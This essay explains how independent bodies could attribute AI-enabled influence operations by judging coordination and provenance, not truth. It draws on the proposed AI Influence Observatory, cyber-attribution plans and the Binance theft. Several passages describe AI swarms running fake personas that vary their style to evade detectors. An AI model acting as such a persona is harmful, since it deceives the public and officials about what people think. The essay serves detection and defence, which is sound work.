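# Designing independent institutions that attribute AI-enabled harms without judging what is true

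## What the body is for and where the proposal comes from

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it or how it works. Governments, political parties and hired firms ran such operations long before AI, but they needed people to write the posts and maintain the false accounts. Language models, which are AI systems that produce text, can do much of that work. One operator could use them to run thousands of fake personas that post, argue and reply.

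Suppose a city is about to vote on selling its water company. Over ten days, several thousand accounts come out in favour of the sale. They write in different styles, a few have been posting about football for a year, and they reply sensibly when challenged. Councillors and local reporters take this for a change in public opinion. Opponents of the sale say the accounts are fake, and if they are wrong, they are dismissing the views of several thousand real residents. Nobody in the city is well placed to settle the dispute. The platform holds the records, but fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in its revenue. The council has a side in the vote, and a university group investigating the accounts can see only their public posts.

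An attribution body is an institution that could investigate a case like this and publish an answer that both camps have some reason to accept. The best-known recent plan for one appears in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science*. In a University of British Columbia news item, *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), the article's first author, Daniel Thilo Schroeder of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, defines "synthetic consensus" as "the illusion that 'everyone agrees,' engineered at scale".

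The real cases on record are smaller or less complete than the invented one. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst that accompanied the *Science* article, cites two. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm, which it tied to 968 accounts on X that impersonated Americans. The essay also cites documents, released by the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, that describe GoLaxy, a system built around data harvesting, profiling and AI personas. In the bot farm case, a government made the finding about a rival state, and a reader who distrusts that government has good reason to want a second opinion.

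### The terms

Attribution is a reasoned finding about who or what produced an event, stated with a degree of confidence. "One operator very probably ran these accounts with a language model" is an attribution, even though it names nobody. "A firm working for the bidder ran them" is also an attribution, but it requires much more evidence. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content or an account came from, such as the account's registration date or the software that made its profile picture. Investigators use provenance as evidence for attribution, but that record may be sparse or forged.

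Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are linked. It does not require AI, because an office of paid staff posting under false names qualifies. Some influence operations do not involve it, such as a single fake newspaper site that hides its owner and has no network of accounts.

An AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities that pursue a shared goal and adapt to responses. (Reporters also use the word for groups of AI agents that break into computer systems, as CBS News did in *What is an "AI swarm"* in September 2026.) Schroeder and colleagues define malicious swarms more strictly. Their definition requires agents that keep their identities and memory over time, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement and replies, operate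 with minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. The variation matters most to an investigator, because older detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and a swarm that varies its slang and posting hours shows much less of that similarity. Minimal human oversight is hard to prove from outside, because an observer can see the accounts but not who runs them. A body that required such proof before calling a group of accounts a swarm would therefore seldom be able to use the term.

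AI-enabled harm, the widest of these terms, is damage caused by an act that an AI system generated, ran or materially helped. It includes swarms, a fabricated video of a civic leader endorsing a candidate, a wave of machine-written abuse that drives a journalist offline, and a phone call that uses a cloned voice to defraud one pensioner of her savings. The plan in *Science* concerns influence on publics, so the phone fraud would fall outside it.

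How much of this is already happening depends on what counts as a swarm. Walulya (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, distinguishes swarms from AI-assisted content production and from synthetic personas that people manage centrally, and finds no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale. CXOTalk's *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, the page for an interview with Schroeder and his co-author Jonas Kunst, describes swarms as having moved to "documented reality", but it cites AI-generated content aimed at the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India and the United States, which is not the same as a swarm. Walulya's reading fits the known cases better. An attribution body would therefore mostly handle mixed operations for some time, with people directing and AI systems writing, and it would need categories that fit them.

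Such campaigns may not change minds. During the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues report this themselves and suggest that the operation was limited by the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI could overcome. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Either way, the councillors in the example need to know whether the crowd is real, because they may act on it even if no voter does.

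### The observatory in *Science*

The article, which has 22 authors, appeared on 22 January 2026. Schroeder led the work with Kunst, a professor of communication, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026). Most of the article's four pages cover the threat and other defences: detectors that run continuously on platforms, optional "AI shields" that label suspect posts for users, stronger proof of where accounts come from, and ways to cut the profits of firms that sell manipulation. The article describes the "AI Influence Observatory" in six sentences and mentions it again in the closing paragraph, so nearly all of its design remains to be done.

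The body's members would be academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions, each a node in a network. Schroeder and colleagues set it three goals: to standardise evidence so that findings from different countries can be compared, to improve situational awareness by tracking events across platforms and borders as they happen, and to make a collective response faster. The article's passage on harassment suggests that speed matters because a target may have left public life by the time monitors can tell an AI campaign from real criticism.

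The proposal rejects another goal, to "impose top-down reputational penalties". That distinction would be harder to maintain in practice, because a report that names a consultancy as the operator of three thousand fake voters will damage that consultancy, whatever the body intended.

The network would rely on "narrowly defined, privacy-preserving inputs", which the proposal does not specify. Platforms might, for example, share when accounts acted and how they were linked, with names and private messages removed. Independent analysts would work in "vetted researcher sandboxes". A sandbox is usually a closed computing environment where approved people can examine data but cannot take it away. Reports from civil society, investigative journalists and whistleblowers would complement the technical signals and let investigators check one kind of evidence against another. This part of the plan looks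 sound, because statistics may show that accounts act together but rarely show who paid for the activity, which a former employee with invoices can document.

Severe cross-border incidents would go to a separate "impartial multilateral investigatory mechanism", which would evaluate claims and publish verified incident reports. The observatory would not impose penalties itself, but national or regional regulators could draw on the reports for their own enforcement and economic sanctions.

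The six sentences don't make clear whether the multilateral mechanism is an organ of the network or a separate institution that the network supplies with evidence. In one sentence the mechanism publishes the verified reports, but the next calls them "the observatory's verified incident reports". It is also unclear who would publish a finding on a purely domestic case like the water vote, or who would decide that an incident is severe. Domestic cases are not a minor category, since the same article describes domestic political elites and parties as major drivers of disinformation.

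Supporting a sanction also takes more than detecting a fake crowd. Marcus and colleagues ask the observatory only to detect when an apparent public "is actually a coordinated swarm", without policing content or deciding who is right. (The article favours judging behaviour rather than content so that nobody has to act as arbiter of truth.) But a regulator needs a person, a company or a state to sanction, so the use foreseen for the reports in the *Science* article requires a harder kind of attribution than the essay's mandate promises.

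### From a UN body to a network

In the 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues originally called for oversight "anchored by a UN-backed AI Influence Observatory", with member-state delegates on its governing board. By the time *Science* published the article, the observatory had become a distributed network, and the authors revised the preprint to use the same wording. City Research Online, the repository of City St George's, University of London, labels its copy "the accepted version", but that copy contains the early text with the UN-backed body.

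| | 2025 draft | *Science* article | Essay by Marcus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One UN-backed body | Network of academic groups, NGOs and multilateral institutions | Network of independent academic groups and NGOs |
| Place of governments | Member-state delegates on the board | Governments launch it; regulators use its reports | No government-run body |
| Material | Anonymised signals from platforms and AI model providers; reports from civil-society labs | Narrow, privacy-preserving inputs; civil-society reports, journalism, whistleblowers | Evidence of bot-like networking, collected to a common standard |
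| Output | Rapid advisories; searchable database of verified incidents | Verified incident reports; "open incident telemetry" | Verified reports |

Two of the changes usefully narrow the task. The published article drops the draft's plan for advisories to rank each incident by "provenance confidence and projected civic harm". Investigators can use evidence to argue about confidence in an incident's origin, but projecting harm would have required forecasting a campaign's effect on a society, and research on past campaigns gives little basis for that. The article also drops the draft's phrase "public certification of incidents", which would have given each finding official endorsement.

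The published plan also leaves out the draft's governing board, which had seats for governments, and includes no other way to settle disputes between members. If a university in one country and an NGO in another reach opposite conclusions about the same accounts, the plan provides no way to decide which conclusion the observatory publishes.

The article and the essay appear to disagree about the role of governments. The article closes with the hope that "governments launch an AI Influence Observatory", while the essay, written by three of the same people, says it "cannot be a government-run 'Ministry of Truth'". The two positions can be reconciled, since a parliament could found and endow a body without having any say in its findings. But that would take rules about money, appointments and dismissal, and neither text supplies any. The article also warns that governments could turn poorly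 designed mandates into political weapons, and that domestic elites may not wish to constrain tools that help their own campaigns. A governing party that runs fake accounts, for example, would have a conflict of interest in founding the body meant to expose them.

In the closing paragraph, Schroeder and colleagues also call for "open incident telemetry", meaning a public stream of data about incidents. A verified incident report, by contrast, is a finding that has passed the body's rules on evidence and review. A stream is quick and other researchers can check it, but it would also include untested suspicions. Some of these would be false positives, in which detectors wrongly mark real people or groups as fake or coordinated. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots movements often come in bursts that are hard to distinguish from malicious coordination, and that people can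 discredit someone by falsely calling them a bot. An observatory that published raw flags would give such accusers material to use.

### What exists at the end of 2026

By early December 2026 nobody had publicly announced founding, funding or piloting the AI Influence Observatory, which its authors describe as a proposal. EU DisinfoLab's page for a June 2026 webinar where Schroeder spoke, *From botnets to AI swarms*, listed the observatory among the responses that his papers "propose", while the AI shields had reached a prototype. At the end of July he was still arguing for an observatory in a SINTEF press release, AlphaGalileo's *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms*. The Norwegian version, Forskning.no's *Advarer mot påvirkning fra ondsinnede KI-svermer* (2026), leads with his warning that the lack of insight into the platforms has itself become a threat. A network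 of universities with no platform data would be in the same position as the university group in the water example.

He has since worked on another of the article's recommendations, using simulation to test detectors. Schroeder (2026), in *IO Factory*, presents software that simulates whole influence campaigns on an artificial platform with up to 100,000 agents. It records who the actors are, what their aims are, which simulated users see which posts, and how much those users' programmed beliefs then change. The belief figures are settings in a model and are not evidence about real voters. Because the experimenter knows who did what in a simulated campaign, investigators could try their attribution methods on it and count their mistakes, which they can rarely do with a live case. The software is a research tool and does not investigate incidents.

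Several organisations already carry similar names. The International Observatory on Information and Democracy, a project of the Forum on Information and Democracy, exists to aggregate and synthesise existing research, according to its report *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* (2024). *AI observatories as democratic infrastructure*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes "AI observatories" more broadly, as bodies that map where AI systems are in use, assess their effects on different groups and produce independent research. An attribution body could borrow staff and working methods from either. Its own job would be to identify who or what was behind a particular set of accounts in a particular week. Researchers drew up plans for bodies that would do a comparable job for cyberattacks years before anyone wrote about AI swarms.

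## Setting a mandate that does not require judging truth

Before anyone collects data, the founders of an attribution body have to write down what kinds of findings it is allowed to make, because a finding outside those limits gives the accused an easy reason to dismiss the rest. The plan in *Science* would start by limiting investigators to whether accounts are what they appear to be, leaving aside whether their posts are true.

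Schroeder and colleagues start from an old result that the pooled judgement of many people can beat an expert's, but only while those people judge independently. One operator posting through a thousand personas ends that independence, because readers count a single opinion a thousand times. This can happen even when the posts are true. In the water vote, every post could be accurate about the price on offer, and the council would still be wrong about how many residents wanted the sale. The deception is about who controls the accounts and whether they act together. An investigator can check both without judging whether the posts are true, so a system that looks at provenance and coordination avoids "the intractable role of a central arbiter of truth".

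The article makes this argument for detectors on platforms, and Marcus and colleagues apply it to the observatory. The need for people to accept the findings is a better reason for restraint than doubt about whether truth can be established. The argument does not assume such doubt, and Schroeder and colleagues even remark that professional fact-checkers have proved accurate and consistent. But an opponent can reject a fact-check by pointing to the checker's politics. It is harder to dispute a finding that nine hundred accounts came from one machine in one afternoon.

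This restriction excludes some deception, such as a minister lying to two million followers under her own name. Investigators still cannot ignore text. Marcus and colleagues want detectors to look for improbable correlations in "semantic trajectories", meaning how accounts' subjects and opinions shift over time, and software can measure those shifts only by processing the posts. The wording of posts can therefore be evidence that accounts are linked, as long as the body does not rule on whether what the posts claim is true.

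### Actors, behaviour and content

Investigators already have terms for this division. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) splits online deception campaigns into three parts. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns and hide their identity and intent. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques, from automated accounts to paid engagement, that make a few actors look like many more. Harmful content is the material itself, such as false medical advice or hate speech.

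A finding that a group of accounts acted together, or that a language model wrote their replies, is about behaviour. A finding that a consultancy ran the accounts is about an actor. The mandate would rule out a finding that their claims about water prices are false, because that concerns content. François also classifies deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) as content, which makes them difficult to handle for any institution that promises to stay away from content.

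Facebook applied the distinction between behavior and content in March 2019, when it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. The company said it acted on "their behavior, not the content they posted", because the people behind the accounts had coordinated and used fake identities. According to François, later analysis found that the material included hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs. Facebook's stated grounds would have applied even if the pictures had been genuine.

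Another of her examples shows what an attribution body gives up by not judging whether content is true. On 11 September 2014, Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, with supporting videos and a website. Officials soon recognised a hoax. It emerged only later that the accounts were coordinated, and platforms and the US government took years to confirm that Russia's Internet Research Agency had run them. Frightened residents most needed to know whether the accident was real, which was also the quickest question to answer. An attribution body would have had to refer them to the local authorities.

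### Five questions that a mandate may cover

People who ask what happened in the water vote may be asking any of five things:

- Were the accounts coordinated?
- Was AI used?
- Who ran the campaign?
- Did harm follow?
- Would it have happened without AI?

None of these questions requires a ruling on whether selling the water company is a good idea or whether the posts describe the sale correctly, but some are answerable far more often than others. Coordination and AI use leave traces in the accounts and their posts, while naming an operator usually takes records from outside the platform, such as payments. Regulators need a name to act on, so a workable mandate has to permit naming the operator. It should cover identity and concealment but not motive, because account data will rarely show why a firm's client wanted the sale to go through.

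The remaining two, about harm and about a world without AI, need more care.

### Whether harm followed

François's scheme does not cover a campaign's consequences. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) set out an extended version for the EU, called ABCDE, which adds degree and effect. *ABCDE Framework*, a guide from the website Debunk.org, defines degree as the audiences a campaign targeted and reached, and effect as its overall impact. Degree can mostly be measured by counting, but measuring effect requires knowing what people would have thought or done without the campaign.

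The study behind the *Science* article's remarks on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation shows how much work that takes. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a panel of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016, again just before the election, and afterwards about their vote. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account the respondents followed, 1.2 billion in all, and identified those from the Russian accounts using lists Twitter had released. They counted an exposure whenever such a post would have appeared in a respondent's feed, though they could not know who had read it.

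Ten percent of respondents accounted for 98% of exposure to the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many of the Russian accounts' posts as Democrats or independents, so the material went largely to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

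Eady and colleagues then compared each person's earlier and later answers on eight policy issues, on how far apart the candidates seemed, and on the vote. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in those answers. They estimated the change in the vote for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, compared with no exposure, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. That makes a large effect unlikely, but the interval just includes a shift of 0.77 points, Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin. The data are also observational and cover only one platform.

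The researchers never had to decide whether a Russian post was true, so the harm question is compatible with the behaviour rule. But they needed a survey that began before anyone knew what it would be used for, and the results appeared more than six years after the vote. They also relied on Twitter to identify the Russian accounts and could not check how it did so. An attribution body could give other researchers identifications they can check, but it would seldom be able to measure effects itself.

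It should also avoid guessing at a campaign's effect on opinion, because a report that says a campaign "swung the vote", on thin evidence, could help the operator. Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, and Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure. The safer rule is to publish measured reach and documented losses, such as a councillor who said she closed her account because she had received four thousand abusive messages, and to leave effects on opinion to longer studies.

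### Whether it would have happened without AI

Investigators named a culprit within days of the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but experts kept disagreeing about the part AI had played. That makes the theft a useful case, even though it was not an influence operation and the proposed body would not handle it.

The thieves took about $6.3 billion on or around 29 October. Two days later the FBI said that North Korea "was responsible" (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI and the US Secret Service both blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor.

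*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) relays Binance's own account of the break-in, in which AI was involved from the start, though not in the way "AI attack" suggests. In June, an employee who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to run malicious code as part of a job interview. In October, the attackers used that engineer's machine to exploit one of Binance's internal AI tools.

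Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, regards the internal tool as the only novelty. He told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that it helped the attackers reach two more engineers' computers, but said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that experts interviewed by Bloomberg think the hackers may also have used AI to research targets and trick staff, though nobody has confirmed it. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). He was talking about hacking in general, and he has an interest in how people judge the exchange's defences.

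Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but took how fast the attack and the movement of money were as a sign that the thieves used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are fast too. The launderers made about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 digital wallets, but Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thought this was probably automation under human oversight and not the work of an AI agent, as reported by Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The attackers also destroyed many of their tools and traces, so better evidence may never be found.

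Nobody can observe whether the theft would have happened without AI. North Korean groups had stolen from exchanges for years, and they might have reached the same machines another way, perhaps later. A mandate can instead require investigators to establish from evidence which steps an AI system performed, and to explain how they know. On Binance's account, the internal tool meets that test, but the suspected research on targets so far does not. The term "AI-enabled harm" requires nothing more, because it covers acts that AI materially helped, even if they could have happened without it. The water campaign could count as AI-enabled even if forty paid writers could have produced the same posts.

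### Cases that strain the rule

**Deepfakes.** Suppose a video appears in which the city's mayor admits taking money from the bidder. Calling it fake seems to assert that she never made the confession, which is a claim about an event. An institution can instead make a narrower finding, that software generated the video and no camera recorded it. This leaves open whether she said something similar off camera. In practice, the two findings are hard to separate. Newspapers will report that the finding clears her, and the best evidence of forgery may be that she was in hospital on the day the video was supposedly recorded.

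A promise not to judge truth is too broad, because investigators have to judge some facts, such as whether the nurse who supposedly posts about water bills exists. They can decline to judge what a message claims about anything other than its own origin. With a deepfake, the two overlap, because finding out where a recording came from can require facts about the event it shows. The mandate should allow for this. If a recording appears to show a mayor taking money, investigators may use facts about the event to establish the recording's origin, but they must not say whether the mayor took the money.

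*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes partisan apps that send supporters AI-written captions to post from their own accounts, each fitted to the user's background and tone. The paper calls this "cyborg propaganda", in which "identity is authentic, while articulation is synthetic". It cites Greenfly, a company that advertises the ability to "synchronize an army of advocates", but treats such marketing as evidence of what firms say they can do, not of what clients have done.

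A precedent dates from September 2020, before language models were common, when Twitter and Facebook suspended or removed accounts associated with Turning Point Action, a conservative youth organisation, after *The Washington Post* revealed that their posts belonged to a coordinated effort (McGregor, 2020, *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?*). McGregor objected that enlisting supporters in this way is "a routine campaign practice", an objection that Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* also quotes. Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires fake accounts.

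The *Science* article treats authenticity and independence as a pair, but this case has only authenticity. The supporters are real and their number is not inflated, but one office wrote their words. Investigators can report these facts, including whether anyone disclosed who wrote the words, but they should not call the supporters fake or bots. Legislators should decide whether campaigns must disclose their scripts.

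Genuine grassroots movements and covert operators often take part in the same conversation. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) examines how orchestrated operations become entangled with the spontaneous behaviour of online crowds. For example, by election day in 2016, retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts, made up 75–80% of the exposure that Eady and colleagues measured. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that real people on Facebook have also unknowingly shared memes that operators made.

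Investigators have to use statistics to tell a burst of real enthusiasm from a simulated one, and they can misjudge it. The mandate can limit the damage from a mistake by requiring each finding to apply only to listed accounts and never to the cause those accounts support. If one operator ran 1,100 of the 4,000 accounts that backed the water sale, the report should also state that investigators found nothing against the other 2,900.

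Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools might help more people who lack time or fluency in a language to participate, provided that the tools are clearly disclosed and do not impersonate anyone. California's bot law, which François quotes, similarly exempts anyone who discloses the bot. An attribution body could borrow this exemption but leave out the law's requirement of an intent to deceive people about the content of the communication, which would lead the body back to judging messages. A resident who uses a chatbot to correct her grammar without disclosing it isn't an incident either, since she is still speaking as one person.

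### Choosing which cases to investigate

Critics doubt that the behaviour rule is neutral. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), calls defining coordination and inauthenticity "far from a value-free judgment call", because both are matters of degree. François and douek, in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, trace platforms' reporting on such operations to the pressure that followed Russian interference in 2016. A concept formed around foreign troll farms may fit domestic parties badly. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, a literature review on the researcher Fabio Giglietto's website, Hurcombe argues that Meta's use of the term deflects attention from hyperpartisan accounts with verified owners.

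The objection is strongest for case selection. A body could publish twenty accurate reports without ruling on what is true and still mislead the public if all twenty concerned one party. Staff who choose what to investigate have to decide what matters. Relying on complaints doesn't remove the choice, because well-organised groups complain more. HIIG similarly says that who takes part in AI observatories changes which questions they ask and which harms they recognise, and that most well-resourced observatories are in the Global North.

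The critics are right that selection always involves values, but a body can fix those values in advance and let others check how it applies them. It can publish criteria that do not refer to viewpoint, such as the number of accounts, their reach and the closeness of a vote. It can log every referral, including those it turns down, and give its reasons. In the water case, it would have to apply the same thresholds to accounts that opposed the sale and accounts that supported it, and publish the result even if it found nothing. It could also choose part of its caseload at random from the most active public disputes, so that some investigations start without a complainant.

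One report can cover rival camps. The Nation's *A New Form of Propaganda Has Targeted the Central African Republic* describes a Meta report on groups in both Russia and France that were competing for influence in that country. But an attribution body shouldn't aim for equal totals, because if one side runs more fake accounts than the other, it would have to suppress findings to balance them. Outsiders should instead ask whether similar referrals got similar treatment, which they can check in the log. A body that works this way can claim to apply the same rules to everyone, but it shouldn't claim to be neutral in any deeper sense, and it will still face accusations of bias and censorship.

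### A model clause

A founding document could put the mandate like this:

The body investigates whether accounts, messages and recordings are what they appear to be. It does not rule on whether a message's claims are true or its aims desirable, and it may use facts about an event only to establish the origin of a recording. It may find that accounts were coordinated, that an AI system carried out specific steps in an operation, and that a named person or organisation ran the operation, and it states its confidence in each finding. It may report measured reach and documented losses, but does not estimate effects on opinions or votes. Its findings apply to the listed accounts, not to a cause or its supporters. It selects cases by published criteria that do not refer to viewpoint, applies the same tests to every side of a dispute, and publishes its reasons for declining a case.

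Applied to the water vote, the clause sorts findings as follows.

| Question | Place in the scheme | Permitted finding | Forbidden finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the accounts coordinated? | Behaviour | "One operator very probably ran these 1,100 accounts." | "Public support for the sale is fake." |
| Was AI used? | Behaviour; content for recordings | "A language model wrote most of the replies." "Software generated this video." | "The mayor never took money." |
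| Who ran it? | Actor | "A consultancy hired by the bidder ran the accounts." | "The bidder is unfit to own the water company." |
| Did harm follow? | Degree and effect | "The posts appeared in about 60,000 feeds." | "The campaign swung the vote." |
| Would it have happened without AI? | Outside the scheme | "AI wrote the replies, and people chose the targets." | "Without AI there would have been no campaign." |
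| Are the messages true? | Content | None | "The claims about water prices are false." |

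## Choosing between a single body and a network

The founders also have to decide whether to give the mandate to one organisation with its own staff or to several separate groups that investigate the same case and compare results. Schroeder and colleagues chose a network for their observatory. People looking for a trusted way to attribute cyberattacks have argued over the same choice since 2014. They have produced several plans, one of them detailed, but no working institution.

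### Four designs for attributing cyberattacks

The oldest plan would make governments responsible for attribution. *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, a 2014 report by Healey, Mallery and colleagues for the Atlantic Council think tank, proposed a Multilateral Cyber Attribution and Adjudication Council. States would decide by consensus who had run an illegal campaign, and a formal process would then settle the dispute between the countries involved. According to *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, a 2018 survey of such plans by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, the council's findings would lead to enforcement, but it would consider only attacks that legally amounted to armed conflict. Almost no influence operations would meet that threshold.

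Microsoft wanted companies to take part as well. Its policy paper by Charney, English and colleagues (2016), *From Articulation to Implementation*, noted that technology firms often have information that helps show whether a state launched an attack. As CyberScoop described the plan, technical experts from governments and the private sector would work by consensus and publish peer-reviewed attributions of major attacks. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Droz and Stauffacher (2018), in *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace*, a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, doubted the comparison because nuclear weapons need industrial plants and give off radiation, while a handful of people in a room can launch a large cyberattack. A group that small can also launch an AI swarm, and inspectors would have no site to visit.

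A year after Microsoft's paper, *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study that Microsoft paid for, argued for keeping states out of the attribution body. Governments often refuse to show their evidence, they accuse one another for political reasons, and as members they would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations. The study proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations.

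The consortium is the only one of the four plans with a worked-out procedure. A victim asks for an investigation, and a minority of members can vote to accept the case, just as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can, so the majority can't block an awkward case. A small team, often of fewer than ten people, examines the technical evidence. Its members work separately and then look for a consensus, while the rest of the consortium tries to find faults in the first findings. If the members can't agree, they record majority and minority opinions. The parties concerned get a fixed period to respond before publication. The consortium never recommends a punishment, and it can declare that a case can't be answered without government intelligence.

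Most of this would suit an attribution body for influence operations, except the rule that only a victim can start a case. Anyone should be able to refer one. Davis and colleagues ask who the victim was when hackers attacked Ukraine's electrical grid: the control centre, the government, the customers who lost power or the makers of the faulty software. They leave the consortium to decide. In the water vote, every resident might count as a victim, and the council might prefer no investigation at all if it favoured the sale.

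The fourth plan, from Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, is closer to a goal than a design. Grindal, Kuerbis, Badiei and Mueller describe a Transnational Attribution Institution as an "independent entity or set of processes" whose findings even hostile states would see as unbiased. They ask whether it needs a hierarchy or could be a looser network. Droz and Stauffacher proposed such a network in the same year. Its members would investigate separately under common guidelines and then review one another's results, and every published analysis should be repeatable, at least by the other members. The Internet Governance Project's *Just the facts* (2019) argues that peer review can discredit unscientific attributions, but that attributions improve only if investigators apply the scientific method from the first hypothesis onwards.

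| Plan | Members | Decision rule | Evidence rule | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | States | Consensus | Companies contribute data and expertise | No institution followed |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Consensus | Peer review of technical evidence | No institution followed |
| RAND, 2017 | 20–40 experts, no states | Consensus if possible, otherwise majority and minority opinions | Separate analysis, then publication with technical details | No institution followed |
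| Mueller's group and ICT4Peace, from 2018 | Universities, civil society and companies, with the role of governments in dispute | Undecided | Repeatable analysis and peer review | Workshops and a planned test case |

### Why none became the accepted authority

Plans that include states need rival governments to agree on the rules, and then on who is responsible in each case. They have not even agreed on the law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Increasing international cooperation cybersecurity and adapting cyber norms* describes a split between a camp that includes the United States and insists existing international law fully covers cyberspace, and Russia's camp, which wants a new treaty. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* attributes the UN's very limited ability to respond to malicious cyber action to its reliance on consensus. The UN's new permanent forum, the Global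 Mechanism, still requires consensus on both procedure and substance. According to Lawfare, its members could agree on only two working groups, one of which is a vague mixture of all the issues.

Governments also have reasons to keep attribution for themselves. Kuehn (2023) describes public attribution as a political tool that states use or withhold to suit their aims, and an independent authority would take away that choice. A submission to the UN by researchers at Kaspersky and the London School of Economics, which Securelist published, calls attribution "states' sovereign prerogative". Grindal and colleagues ask whether a country would pay for an organisation whose job includes exposing that country's own spies. The multilateral mechanism that the *Science* article proposes for severe incidents would meet the same resistance if governments had to approve its findings.

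RAND's plan avoids the government veto, but nobody has to fund a private consortium or give it data. Grindal and colleagues found that none of the plans they reviewed explained why a security company with first-rate investigators would lend them to a shared body. Practical questions also slowed the network. In August 2019 ICT4Peace gathered more than twenty people from civil society, industry, universities and governments to work out its structure, but Eggenschwiler's *Meeting Report* records that organisation and procedure "remained fairly elusive". The participants preferred fact-finding to public blame for the time being, and wanted governments excluded from some stages of an investigation. The following May, more than two dozen researchers and practitioners were still discussing how to build such a network, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Workshop synopsis building transnational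 attribution day 1* (2020).

A further reason is that victims could often get an answer without a new institution. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 state-sponsored incidents from 2016 to early 2018 and found that somebody had publicly named a perpetrator in 70 of them. Private actors, including security companies and news media, had done so alone in 48 cases, governments alone in 15, and both in 7. The count covers only incidents that became public, so it overstates how often attackers are identified. But it suggests that accusations were common. Accusations that the accused's friends would also believe were scarce, and a new body would have needed years of good work to produce them.

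### The case for many attributors

The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019) that having many separate parties attribute attacks has advantages worth keeping even if a central body is created. Her main example is the hack of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. The committee hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which accused the Russian government in June 2016. Other companies and researchers confirmed this within weeks. The US government made the same accusation that October, but Britain, Australia and New Zealand did not do so until October 2018. A single body working by consensus might have had to wait until its most hesitant member agreed.

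Many attributors also cover a wider range of cases than one would. Governments had mostly accused others of stealing commercial secrets or disrupting systems, while Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, accused the United Arab Emirates of spying on a human rights defender. Officials can be reluctant to condemn what their own agencies do. After hackers stole the US government's personnel records, the director of national intelligence said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". The same argument applies to domestic influence operations, where a governing party may have fake accounts of its own.

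Eichensehr's remaining arguments are about whether people believe an attribution. Companies gain by confirming or debunking a rival's report, which amounts to informal peer review. Different attributors also persuade different people. For example, a security researcher who distrusts a terse government statement may accept a company's detailed report. Public acceptance of a finding then doesn't depend on a single institution's reputation. In the water vote, opponents of the sale might trust the local university, while supporters might trust a business school abroad. If both institutions reached the same result, either camp would find it harder to dismiss.

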